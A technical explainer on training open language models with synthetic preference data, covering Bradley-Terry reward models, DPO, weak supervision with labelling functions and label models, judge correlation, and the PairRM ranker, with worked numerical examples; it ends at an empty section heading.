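# Weak Supervision and Synthetic Preference Data for Fine-Tuning Open Language Models with Reward Models

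## Preference pairs, reward models and the labelling problem

Preference fine-tuning comes late in the training of a language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to follow instructions by imitating worked examples (supervised fine-tuning). Developers then train it on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, the better one marked chosen and the worse one marked rejected. Training on many pairs shifts the model towards whatever separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. The method suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as clarity or tact.

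People labelled the preference pairs in early work, but this has changed for open language models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Lambert (2025) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most of the popular datasets for training directly on preferences are now synthetic. In these datasets, a strong model rates the outputs of other models, and its ratings determine which response is labelled as preferred. More generally, synthetic preference data are pairs whose responses, labels or both come from models or rules instead of people. They are cheap to produce but contain errors. How far they can replace human judgement depends on how those errors affect the model trained on them.

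### From a choice to a score

In February 2025, Lambert asked two chat models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Both poems were competent, and no fact settles which is better. If a labeller prefers poem A to poem B, the resulting record contains the prompt, with A marked as chosen and B as rejected. In some labelling interfaces, labellers also rate how strong the preference is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training.

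A single record carries little information, so developers fit a reward model to many thousands of them. A reward model scores or compares responses as a stand-in for human judgement. The usual kind is pointwise: it reads the prompt and one response and outputs one number. To build it, developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into a score. No labeller ever supplied such scores, only choices, and the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the two:

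P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If poem A scores 1.5 and poem B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability that a labeller picks A is about 0.73. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters.

Training adjusts the scores so that the recorded choices become probable. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

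loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one. The formula allows for some disagreement, since it assigns a probability of about 27% to a labeller choosing B. However, it cannot represent two groups with opposite tastes, because each response has one score for everybody.

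### Two ways to train on preferences

The language model under training is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. It means the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses with high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which training maximises:

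average of r(y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and y is a response the policy generates. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's own responses, and it grows as the policy drifts from the starting model. The coefficient β sets how strongly this drift is penalised. The penalty is included because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data, and because the policy can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

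This objective has an exact solution, in which each response's probability is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β). If A scores one point more than B and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of A against B by e², or about 7.4. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. A small β therefore magnifies every difference in score, including those caused by the reward model's mistakes.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around: if the best policy follows from the reward, the reward also follows from the best policy. It equals β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, which leaves a loss that developers can compute from the policy and the starting model alone:

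loss = −log sigmoid(β · (log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))))

A is the chosen response and B is the rejected one. The term log(π(A)/π₀(A)) measures how much more probable A has become since training began, and the matching term does the same for B. The margin is the first term minus the second. Multiplying it by β gives a difference in score, which the sigmoid converts into the probability that A is preferred to B. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is large when the probability is small.

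At the start the policy equals π₀, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the log-ratios to +2 for A and −3 for B, the loss falls to 0.47 with β = 0.1. The loss is the same if the log-ratios are −2 and −7, which means that the chosen response has become less probable too. Lambert calls this preference displacement and notes that it is common and that its practical effect is not well known.

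Each DPO update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, although the net effect can be to lower both. Pairs that the policy orders wrongly get more weight, which helps when the labels are right. But when a label is wrong and the policy already orders the two responses correctly, the pair counts as a mistake and gets extra weight. The loss also does not account for how much better the chosen response is.

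Lambert reports that reinforcement learning slightly outperforms DPO in several comparisons. He still recommends that most practitioners start with DPO on synthetic pairs, because it needs no sampling during training and because the data usually matter more than the algorithm.

### Why human labels are the bottleneck

The most obvious reason to use synthetic preference data is cost. Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated similar costs in *Human or Synthetic?*. They divided an earlier project's crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 by its number of samples to get about $1.30 per human pair. Their own synthetic pairs cost one to two cents each, including the writing of the responses. A thousand dollars therefore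 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones for a general helpfulness task.

They then trained three open models of seven to eight billion parameters on synthetic and human data at matched budgets. Synthetic data gave most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars, after which performance levelled off or fell. Human data did little at that price but kept improving the models as spending rose. At $13,000, human data had overtaken the synthetic peak on helpfulness for two of the three models, but on summarisation for none. The synthetic pairs had a recent model's responses as well as a model's labels, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. A language model also judged the results. The comparison still shows that price per label and value per label are separate matters.

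Human labellers also disagree with one another, and agreement rates of roughly three in four recur across projects. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers comparing two summaries agreed 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement ranged from about 65% to about 85%, and comparisons between two samples from the same policy were the hardest. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% but tripled the labour. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, agreement was 72.6% among the labellers who produced the training data and 77.3% in a separate group. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had earlier reported the same difficulty with similar outputs. The researchers agreed with their hired labellers on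 only 38% of sentiment judgements and 46% of summary judgements, where random guessing would give 25%.

Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness or fatigue, which more votes can average out, but some has other causes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) separates three assumptions behind the usual pipeline: that each person has a preference about the responses, that the labelling task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the truth when people differ. Any of these can fail. For example, a labeller may have no preference between two goldfish poems and click anyway, or two labellers may want different things from a poem. While working on *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of open reward models, the developers found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on accidental features such as text formatting.

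Human labels also become outdated during training, because each one compares two particular responses and the trained policy produces different ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this distribution shift among the common sources of error in preference data, along with annotators whose standards drift over time. The remedy is to collect new comparisons, but human labelling is slow and expensive. Lambert describes a typical contract with a labelling company as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and a contract of about $500,000 counts as small.

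In reinforcement learning, on-policy responses come from the current version of the model being trained, while off-policy responses come from other models or earlier versions. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses this strict definition. Work on preference data often relaxes it, and Lambert notes that "on-policy" there can mean responses from the same family of models. Even a dataset that starts strictly on-policy becomes off-policy as training changes the model, unless someone samples and labels new responses.

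### Two meanings of weak supervision

Having a person read each pair is too expensive to repeat whenever the labels need renewing, so the labels have to come from another source. Machine learning researchers have long used "weak supervision" to describe this approach, in two senses that are easy to confuse.

In the narrow sense, weak supervision means training on labels from cheap, noisy sources and combining several sources to reduce their errors. An engineer writes small rules, called labelling functions, that each choose one of the two responses or abstain. A statistical model, called the label model, estimates how reliable each rule is and outputs a probability for every label.

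The broad sense of weak supervision covers any learning from a few labelled examples and a large unlabelled collection, which many researchers call semi-supervised learning. Self-training is its oldest form. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) describes how a teacher model learns from the small labelled set and labels the unlabelled examples, after which a student model learns from both sets. Developers often keep only the labels in which the teacher has high confidence. Self-training doesn't require rules or votes. A single teacher supplies all the new labels, so no independent source can expose its mistakes.

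### The loop and its sources of labels

Pace and colleagues applied self-training to preference pairs, and other groups used the same construction with DPO. One pass, or round, has four steps:

1. Sample. The policy writes N responses to each prompt.
2. Rank. A reward model or another source of labels orders them.
3. Pair. The best response becomes the chosen one and the worst becomes the rejected one.
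4. Train. The policy learns from the new pairs, usually through DPO.

Pace and colleagues instead used the pairs to train a better reward model, which they then used to train the policy. A related method, best-of-N, keeps only the top-ranked response. Developers also use it without any training, to pick the answer a user sees.

Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one makes the preference label more reliable. Suppose five goldfish poems score 2.1, 1.4, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that the poem scoring 1.4 beats the one scoring 0.9 is only 0.62, while the probability that the best beats the worst is 0.94. These probabilities are still only as good as the reward model's scores, and a model that overrates rhyme will put rhyming poems at the top of the list.

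The ranking can come from three sources. Rules take the fewest resources. For example, a short program can check whether every sentence in a goldfish poem starts with the letter g, as the prompt asked, but it can't judge which of two poems that meet this requirement is more charming. A trained ranker covers far more prompts. PairRM, the best-known example here, is a small model that compares two responses and outputs which is better. It was trained on earlier preference labels, so any tastes and errors in those labels can carry over into every new pair.

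The remaining source is a prompted language model, which is known as AI feedback. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was an early large-scale case. A model read two responses and a written principle, then chose the response that fitted the principle better. Banerjee and colleagues used a more recent version, in which a 32-billion-parameter model compared each pair 32 times and the majority decided the label. The order of the responses was shuffled to cancel any preference for a position. On average, 91.9% of the votes matched the majority on helpfulness and 88.1% on summarisation. The model was far more consistent than human labellers, but it can make the same mistake in all 32 comparisons.

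Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic data have low noise and high bias. As a training dataset grows, random errors partly cancel, but each added pair reinforces a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Measuring the result with AlpacaEval

The preference for longer answers also affects evaluation. Much of the published evidence on synthetic pairs consists of win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test with 805 instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. The same version of GPT-4 Turbo then compares the two answers and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

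*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily verbosity changes AlpacaEval win rates. The baseline model's win rate dropped to 22.9% when it was told to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

Their correction fits a regression to the judge's outputs, with three terms inside a sigmoid for the model, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and average the resulting predictions. This average, the length-controlled win rate, estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For example, suppose the model term is 0.2, the length term is 0.46, and the instruction term is left out. The predicted chance of a win is 66% with the length term and 55% without it.

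With the correction, the concise and verbose versions of the baseline scored 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With so few models, this improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). The correction lowered the scores of some models trained on synthetic pairs. A Mistral model that the company Snorkel AI had tuned with PairRM, answering with the best of 16 samples, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Its answers were about 28% longer than the baseline's. Claude 3 Opus, which gave shorter answers, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

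Raw and length-controlled win rates are different measurements, so a comparison between papers has to use the same one. Dubois and colleagues also note that the instructions are fairly simple and in English, and that their regression corrects only the judge's length bias. A model trained on labels from GPT-4 or a similar judge may score well partly because it has learned that judge's preferences.

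## How noisy rules are combined into preference labels

A single rule is usually a poor source of preference labels. A program that always picks the longer of two answers can label a million pairs in minutes, but it may be right only slightly more often than chance. Data programming combines several such rules into one better label. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Data Programming* for tasks such as finding sentences in scientific papers that link a gene to a disease, where an expert would otherwise have to read every sentence.

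### Votes, abstentions and the label model

For a preference pair, a labelling function can output 1 for response A, −1 for response B and 0 to abstain. Abstaining makes narrow rules useful. For instance, a rule can vote against a response that contains an insult and abstain on the many pairs where neither response contains one.

Each rule has two parameters: β, the probability that it votes at all, and α, the probability that a vote is right. The simplest label model assumes that, given the true label, the rules make mistakes independently (conditional independence). The probability of a pattern of votes is then a product with one factor for each rule: βα for a right vote, β(1 − α) for a wrong one and 1 − β for an abstention. Because the true label is unknown, the model sums this probability over both possible labels. The values of α and β are also unknown in advance, so fitting the model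 means finding the values that make the votes across the whole dataset as probable as possible. This requires no labelled examples, because the model estimates accuracy entirely from how often the rules agree.

Three voters are enough to show how this works. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, solved the case with a short formula. Suppose three rules always vote and are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Rescale each accuracy to a = 2α − 1, so that a coin toss has the value 0 and a perfect rule has the value 1. The rules then have values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If their errors are independent, two rules agree at a rate of (1 + a₁a₂)/2, which gives 62%, 56% and 54% for the three possible pairings. An engineer who sees only these agreement rates can work backwards to the products 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08, and from there to the first rule:

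a₁ = √(a₁a₂ · a₁a₃ / a₂a₃) = √(0.24 · 0.12 / 0.08) = 0.6

This corresponds to an accuracy of 80%, and the other two accuracies are calculated the same way. Two rules would not be enough, because one agreement rate can't determine two accuracies. The agreement rates would also be the same if the three rules were wrong 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, so the method has to assume that the rules are better than chance on average.

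Ratner and colleagues proved that, with a fixed set of rules, the error of a model trained on the resulting labels falls as the unlabelled data grow, at the same rate as it would with hand-labelled data. The proof requires the rules' votes to follow the assumed model and to contain everything that the example's features reveal about the label. The simplified version also assumes rules that are right 80% to 90% of the time, well above what simple rules for preferences achieve.

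### From votes to a probability

Once the model has estimated the accuracies, it combines votes by adding log-odds. The log-odds of a rule with accuracy α are log(α/(1 − α)), counted as positive for a vote for A and negative for a vote for B. Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, measured several rules on MT-Bench, a set of about 3,300 comparisons that mostly graduate students had judged. A rule that preferred the longer response was right 69.97% of the time. A rule that preferred the response with more numbers in it reached 63.50%, and one that preferred the response that was harder to read reached 60.45%. Suppose the first two vote for A and the third votes for B:

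0.85 + 0.55 − 0.42 = 0.98, and sigmoid(0.98) ≈ 0.73

The label is therefore A, with a probability of 0.73. A majority vote would also have chosen A. The two methods choose the same winner whenever all three of these rules vote, because any two of the weights add up to more than the third. The weights make a difference when a rule abstains. If the length rule votes for A, the numbers rule votes for B and the reading rule abstains, a majority vote is tied, while the label model gives A a probability of 0.57.

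*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), which describes the software that made data programming widely usable, examines when such weighting improves on a majority vote. Weighting helps most when a moderate number of rules vote on each example. If few vote, they seldom conflict, and if very many vote, a plain majority is already close to the best possible answer. In five applications with 1.2 to 2.3 votes per example, weighting raised label accuracy over a majority vote by 0.1 to 7.0 percentage points.

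Training can also use this probability by averaging the loss over both outcomes, with weights of 0.73 for A winning and 0.27 for B winning, instead of treating A as the certain winner. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the reward model scores A about 0.98 above B, which is again the sum of the log-odds. A hard label would keep pushing the two scores apart without limit.

### Correlated rules and false confidence

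The calculation above treats length and the count of numbers as separate evidence, but a longer answer has more room for numbers. In the extreme case, the second rule would repeat the first and its vote would add nothing. The correct sum would be 0.85 − 0.42, which makes the probability of A about 0.60, but a label model that assumes independence would still output 0.73. The error grows with every repetition. Five copies of the length rule would produce a probability of 0.99 from evidence that supports only 0.70.

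Correlation between rules also distorts the estimates of their accuracy, since these are based on how often the rules agree. Ratner and colleagues give an extreme example with ten rules. Five always vote alike and are right half the time, while the other five make independent errors and are right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent rates the first five as 100% accurate and the other five as 50% accurate, because it treats the vote of the group that agrees perfectly as the truth.

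Preference rules are especially prone to this problem because they are so weak. On HH-RLHF, a set of about 169,000 pairs that crowdworkers labelled for the AI company Anthropic, the length rule was right 52.36% of the time and the reading rule 52.74%. If their errors were independent, the two would agree on 50.1% of pairs. In the 14,472 pairs that Hauptvogel and colleagues used to develop their rules, chance would typically move that rate by about 0.4 percentage points. If the two rules agree on clearly more than 50.1% of pairs, the cause must be something other than their accuracy, most likely that both measure the surface of the same text.

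The 2016 version of data programming lets engineers tell the label model which rules overlap by giving it a hand-drawn graph of their dependencies. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) and *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (2019) give methods for finding these dependencies from the votes alone. However, according to its documentation, the public Snorkel software has a label model that assumes the rules are conditionally independent, so its users have to look out for redundant rules.

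### Writing rules for preference data

Hauptvogel and colleagues used Snorkel to extend four preference datasets: HH-RLHF, MT-Bench and two versions of UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. In the three larger datasets, they kept the original labels for between 1% and 10% of the pairs and removed them from most of the rest. They used this small part to design the rules and calibrate the label model, which then relabelled the pairs whose labels had been removed. MT-Bench was too small to divide this way, so they generated about 24,000 new pairs by having two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, answer the same prompts.

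They began with features that a program can compute without understanding the text, and compared the averages for chosen and rejected responses. The resulting rules favour the response that is longer, is harder to read on the Flesch scale (which is based on word and sentence length), has a lower ratio of distinct words to total words, contains more numbers, or has a more positive tone according to a sentiment dictionary. They kept some rules whose differences were not statistically significant, and relied on the label model to give these little weight. Several of the features overlap by construction. For example, a longer text repeats more of its words, so its ratio of distinct words tends to be lower.

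Two further kinds of rule look for particular wording. GPT-4 proposed regular expressions (search patterns for text) that might be typical of good or bad responses. For example, expressions of uncertainty might indicate a rejected response, and lists of pros and cons might indicate a chosen one. The researchers kept a pattern if it was frequent enough and appeared at least 10% more often in one group than in the other. They also collected lists of offensive, harmful and vulgar words from the internet. All three kinds of words were more common in rejected responses in HH-RLHF, but harmful and vulgar words were more common in chosen responses in the UltraFeedback sets. The researchers doubted that this reversal would hold for new data, so they used the word lists only for HH-RLHF. A label model could not have made this decision, because it works from the votes and cannot identify which patterns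 are accidental.

Each rule abstains when the two responses have the same value, and outside cut-off points the researchers chose from the data. The cut-offs lower coverage, the share of pairs on which a rule votes, in order to raise accuracy. The researchers did not search for the best cut-offs because they wanted rules that would also work on other pairs.

| Labelling function | HH-RLHF coverage | HH-RLHF accuracy | MT-Bench coverage | MT-Bench accuracy |
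|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 88.54% | 52.36% | 95.32% | 69.97% |
| Reading ease | 74.50% | 52.74% | 69.26% | 60.45% |
| Lexical diversity | 50.81% | 53.65% | 62.13% | 61.69% |
| Sentiment | 83.68% | 52.39% | 69.93% | 59.39% |
| Count of numbers | 6.99% | 53.31% | 63.47% | 63.50% |
| Regular expressions | 27.93% | 54.40% | 30.62% | 58.54% |
| Offensive words | 1.31% | 60.00% | – | – |
| Harmful words | 4.42% | 57.75% | – | – |
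| Vulgar words | 1.89% | 57.30% | – | – |

On HH-RLHF, the most accurate rules vote on almost nothing, and the rules that vote on most pairs are barely better than chance.

### Confidence thresholds

Hauptvogel and colleagues rounded the label model's probability P to a hard label and defined confidence as the larger of P and 1 − P. They then discarded pairs below a confidence threshold, hoping to improve label quality. Of the 24,160 pairs generated for MT-Bench, 16,622 passed a threshold of 0.95 and 1,902 passed 0.999.

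The accuracies in the table show that these confidences are much too high. If the errors of the nine HH-RLHF rules were independent, the highest possible confidence for any pair would be 0.85. A pair would reach it when all nine rules voted for the same response, because their log-odds, starting from even odds, would add up to 1.77. Yet the label model gave 15,810 of the 130,248 HH-RLHF pairs a confidence of at least 0.985, so it must have greatly overestimated the rules' accuracy. Based on the example with ten rules, we would expect this when correlated rules agree.

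The model's confidence was too high on one of the UltraFeedback sets, where about 53% of the pairs had a confidence of at least 0.95. If those figures had been right, the labels would have been at least 74% accurate overall, even if all the other pairs had been labeled at random, but the measured accuracy was 64.45%. A confidence of 0.95 from such a model therefore does not mean that 95% of the labels with that confidence are right. A confidence threshold can still be useful for sorting, since a pair on which many rules agree may be more likely to have the right label than one on which they disagree.

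### Putting the signals in order of importance

Some preferences shouldn't be decided by a vote among rules. For example, a correct answer should usually beat an incorrect one, however many stylistic rules favour the latter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) handles such cases with a decision tree. Its method, HERON, needs a person to rank the available signals by importance. A program compares two responses on the first signal, and the higher-scoring one wins if the difference exceeds a margin, set at one standard deviation of that signal. Otherwise the program moves on to the next signal. If no signal separates the responses, the program discards the pair.

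They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes, which they compared in the order correctness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Suppose each rating has a standard deviation of 1, and response A scores 3 for correctness and 4 for helpfulness, while B scores 4 and 2. The difference of 1 in correctness does not exceed the margin, but the difference of 2 in helpfulness does, so A wins even though B is more correct. The label therefore depends on the margin as well as the order.

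Only one signal decides each pair, so correlated signals can't be counted twice. However, lower-ranked signals can't jointly overrule a higher one, and the label has no probability. Bukharin and colleagues used DPO to train Phi-2, a small open model, on the resulting pairs. Averaged over four automatic judges, it beat the supervised model it started from in 64.57% of comparisons. The better of two baselines that added the ratings into a single reward did so in 57.06%. But the baselines used a different training algorithm, so the gap can't be attributed to the labelling rule alone.

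### Labels from assumed quality

A rule can also rank responses by their source alone, without using the text. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) assumed that larger models, more worked examples in the prompt, and better examples all lead to better responses. They had five configurations of LLaMA answer about 10,000 prompts, and ranked the configurations from the 30-billion-parameter version with three carefully written examples down to the 7-billion version with a single ordinary one. They labeled the response from the higher-ranked configuration as chosen and the response from the lower-ranked one as rejected.

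Because sampling is random, a strong configuration sometimes produces a bad answer, so the researchers added two filters. The first removed responses with phrases such as "I don't know" and kept a pair only if the chosen response was longer than the rejected one or not unusually short. The second, a reward model trained on 20,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, kept only pairs that it ranked in the assumed order. In data programming terms, this amounts to requiring two voters to agree. About 13,000 pairs remained.

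A reward model trained on these pairs agreed with human judgements of helpfulness from HH-RLHF 65.2% of the time. Agreement fell to 63.3% without the Stack Exchange filter and to 55.5% without the text filter. Always picking the longer response gave 59.4% agreement. The assumed order was therefore a weak label on its own, and much of its value depended on a simple check for failed responses.

Kim and colleagues also tested these assumptions. GPT-4 compared each configuration with a fixed opponent, the fine-tuned model Alpaca, in 160 judgements. The 30-billion-parameter model with five ordinary examples won 39 times. The 7-billion-parameter model with three carefully written examples won 52 times, so a good prompt outweighed a fourfold difference in size. The two lowest-ranked configurations each won 12 times, which suggests that the assumed order between them carried almost no information.

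### Combining whole rankings

The sampling loop produces several responses to each prompt, so a labelling source can output a full ranking instead of a vote on one pair. Shin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Universalizing Weak Supervision*, extended the label model to this case. They measure the disagreement between two rankings by the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders. For three poems, the rankings ABC and BAC are at distance 1, and ABC and CBA are at distance 3. The model assigns each source a weight θ and makes its output less probable the further it lies from the true ranking:

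P(source's ranking | true ranking) ∝ e^(−θ · distance)

A source with a large θ rarely produces a ranking far from the true one, while a source with θ near zero ranks nearly at random. The method estimates the weights by converting each ranking into pairwise votes (ten for five responses) and applying the three-voter calculation to them. This again requires at least three sources with independent errors. The combined label is the ranking with the smallest total weighted distance to the sources' rankings.

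The experiments used films and board games, not responses from language models. One experiment ranked sets of five films by their ratings on one website, using ratings from three other sites as weak sources. Models trained on the combined rankings had an average distance of 0.227 from the true order (lower is better), whether the sources had equal or learned weights. Adding three bad sources, including simple heuristics, raised the distance to 0.250 with equal weights and 0.244 with learned weights. The best single website gave 0.229. Learned weights offset only part of the increase in error, and leaving out the bad sources would have been better.

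### Reward models and judges as voters

Rules based on word counts can't measure whether an answer is correct. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) kept the label model but replaced the rules with language models. Their system, Weaver, uses 33 open reward models and prompted judges, most with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 70B generates 100 responses to each question, the 33 models score each response, and Weaver picks the one most likely to be correct.

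An engineer can rewrite a bad rule but has to take a downloaded reward model as it is. The models used in Weaver differed in success rate by up to 37.5 percentage points, and their scores were on different scales. Weaver therefore discards the weakest models and converts the remaining scores into votes of correct or incorrect. It then estimates each model's accuracy from how often pairs of models agree, assuming the votes are conditionally independent. It estimates the overall share of correct responses from a labelled sample of 1% of the data, often only five to ten questions. For preference pairs in shuffled order, that share would be one half by design.

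On four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, Weaver's choice was correct 87.7% of the time on average. The first response alone was correct 68.4% of the time, and picking the most common final answer among the 100 responses gave 72.2%. A plain average of ten reward models that did well on a public leaderboard gave only 69.1%. No method of choosing among the responses could have exceeded 91.9%, the share of questions for which at least one of the 100 was correct. Learning the weights directly from the 1% sample gave accuracy about 20% lower than learning them from a full set of labels, so the unlabelled votes supplied information that the small sample could not.

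Running dozens of large models on every response takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model of about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score. It kept more than 98% of Weaver's performance and used 99.97% less computation to check responses. A model that small could label preference pairs in bulk, but they left training on such labels to future work. Their results also cover only questions with a right answer. If the models agreed on which of two poems was better, their agreement might reflect quality or just length.

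Correlation also remains a problem. Adding verifiers to Weaver brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute partly to biases that the models share on hard questions. Work in 2026 has concentrated on this weakness. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) drops the assumption of conditional independence to correct for agreement that a label model counts more than once. *CARE* (2026) treats each judge model or prompt as a labelling function and allows for confounders, hidden influences that several judges share. It also describes GED, an earlier method for preferences that merges the pairwise choices of three small models and removes cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The merged ranking outperformed a single 72-billion-parameter judge on ten benchmarks. *AGORA* (2026) addresses judges of unequal reliability when data are scarce.

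The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) indicates how severely judges' errors can overlap. By the standard formula for averaging equally correlated votes, n judges are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. Nine judges are worth two independent ones when ρ is about 0.44, and a tenth judge with equally correlated errors would add less than 0.03 of a vote.

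## How a pairwise ranker turns sampled responses into training pairs

A trained ranker replaces the collection of rules with one small model that compares the responses. PairRM descends from PairRanker, which Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) originally built in *LLM-Blender* to choose the best answer to each instruction from eleven open chat models, because no model was best at everything. Vicuna ranked first most often, but on only 21% of 5,000 instructions. A developer building preference pairs also ranks several responses to one prompt, but these usually come from a single model and are more alike.

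### Reading two responses together

PairRanker's input is a single text made up of the prompt, the first response and the second response, with a special marker before each part. An encoder, a language model that reads a whole text at once instead of writing one word by word, processes all three parts together. The words of one response can therefore affect how the encoder represents the words of the other. A small network then combines the encoder's internal vector for the prompt with its vector for each response and outputs one score per response. The difference between the two scores is the ranker's confidence that the first response is better:

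s(A, B) = score of A − score of B, with A first and B second in the input

If two goldfish poems differ only in their last line, a pairwise ranker can compare those lines directly, whereas a pointwise reward model scores each poem separately and has to express the difference as a small gap between the two scores.

Jiang and colleagues compared PairRanker with two pointwise rankers, SimCLS and SummaReranker, using ChatGPT's pairwise judgements to rank the eleven models' answers. PairRanker's picks had an average rank of 3.20, against 3.50 for SimCLS, 3.66 for SummaReranker and 6.14 for a random choice. The advantage was clearer on short texts, such as when a model had to write a sentence from a few given words. On an automatic measure for that task, PairRanker's picks scored 2.5% better than the model's default output, while SummaReranker's scored 1.2% worse. The rankers also differ in their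 training losses, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain comes from reading two answers together.

Reading responses jointly has several drawbacks. Judging five responses takes five readings with a pointwise model but 20 with a pairwise ranker that compares every pair in both orders. The ranker's verdict on a pair can change when the two responses swap places. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order during training, after which the verdicts for the two orders matched more than 90% of the time. With ten pairs per prompt, that could still leave up to one reversal per prompt on average. Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, whereas pointwise scores always give a consistent order.

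A pairwise score also has no meaning outside its pair, but reinforcement learning usually needs a score for a single response. Pace and colleagues therefore used a pairwise ranker only to build training pairs, then trained a pointwise reward model on those pairs.

### What the ranker learned from

Jiang and colleagues trained PairRanker without human preferences. Each instruction came with a reference answer, and the response more similar to it counted as better. They considered three automatic measures of similarity. BERTScore compares the two texts' word representations, BARTScore measures the probability a language model assigns to one text given the other, and BLEURT is a model that imitates human ratings. PairRanker can learn from several measures at once by averaging one output per measure, but the researchers chose BARTScore for the instruction data because it agreed best with ChatGPT's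 rankings. They trained on about five random pairs per instruction instead of all 55, and included the reference answer among the candidates.

Similarity to a reference is a weak label, since a good answer that takes a different approach gets a low score. BARTScore's correlation with ChatGPT's rankings was only 0.38. The trained ranker, which is not given a reference answer, reached 0.47, so training may have averaged out some of the errors in its labels. Another possible explanation is that the ranker partly learned to recognise ChatGPT's style, since ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote about 93% of the reference answers in the dataset and ChatGPT also produced the rankings.

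PairRM keeps the joint reading but learns from preference data. Its model card, LLM-Blender's *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)*, gives its size as 0.4 billion parameters and lists six training datasets:

- OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, which hired labellers judged
- OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, in which people judged answers written with the help of web searches
- synthetic-instruct-gptj-pairwise, a set of instruction responses that is synthetic according to its name
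- HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons
- Chatbot Arena conversations, with votes from the site's visitors
- UltraFeedback, with ratings from GPT-4

The card calls all six datasets "human-preference" datasets, which is wrong for at least UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness (*UltraFeedback*, 2023).

In the best-known use of PairRM, Snorkel AI sampled five responses from a Mistral model for each of 20,000 prompts per round, ranked them with PairRM, and trained on the top and bottom responses with DPO. The company took only the prompts from UltraFeedback and used no responses from outside models. But PairRM had learned from GPT-4's ratings of other responses to prompts in the same collection, so GPT-4's preferences could still influence the policy through the ranker.

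### From comparisons to a ranking

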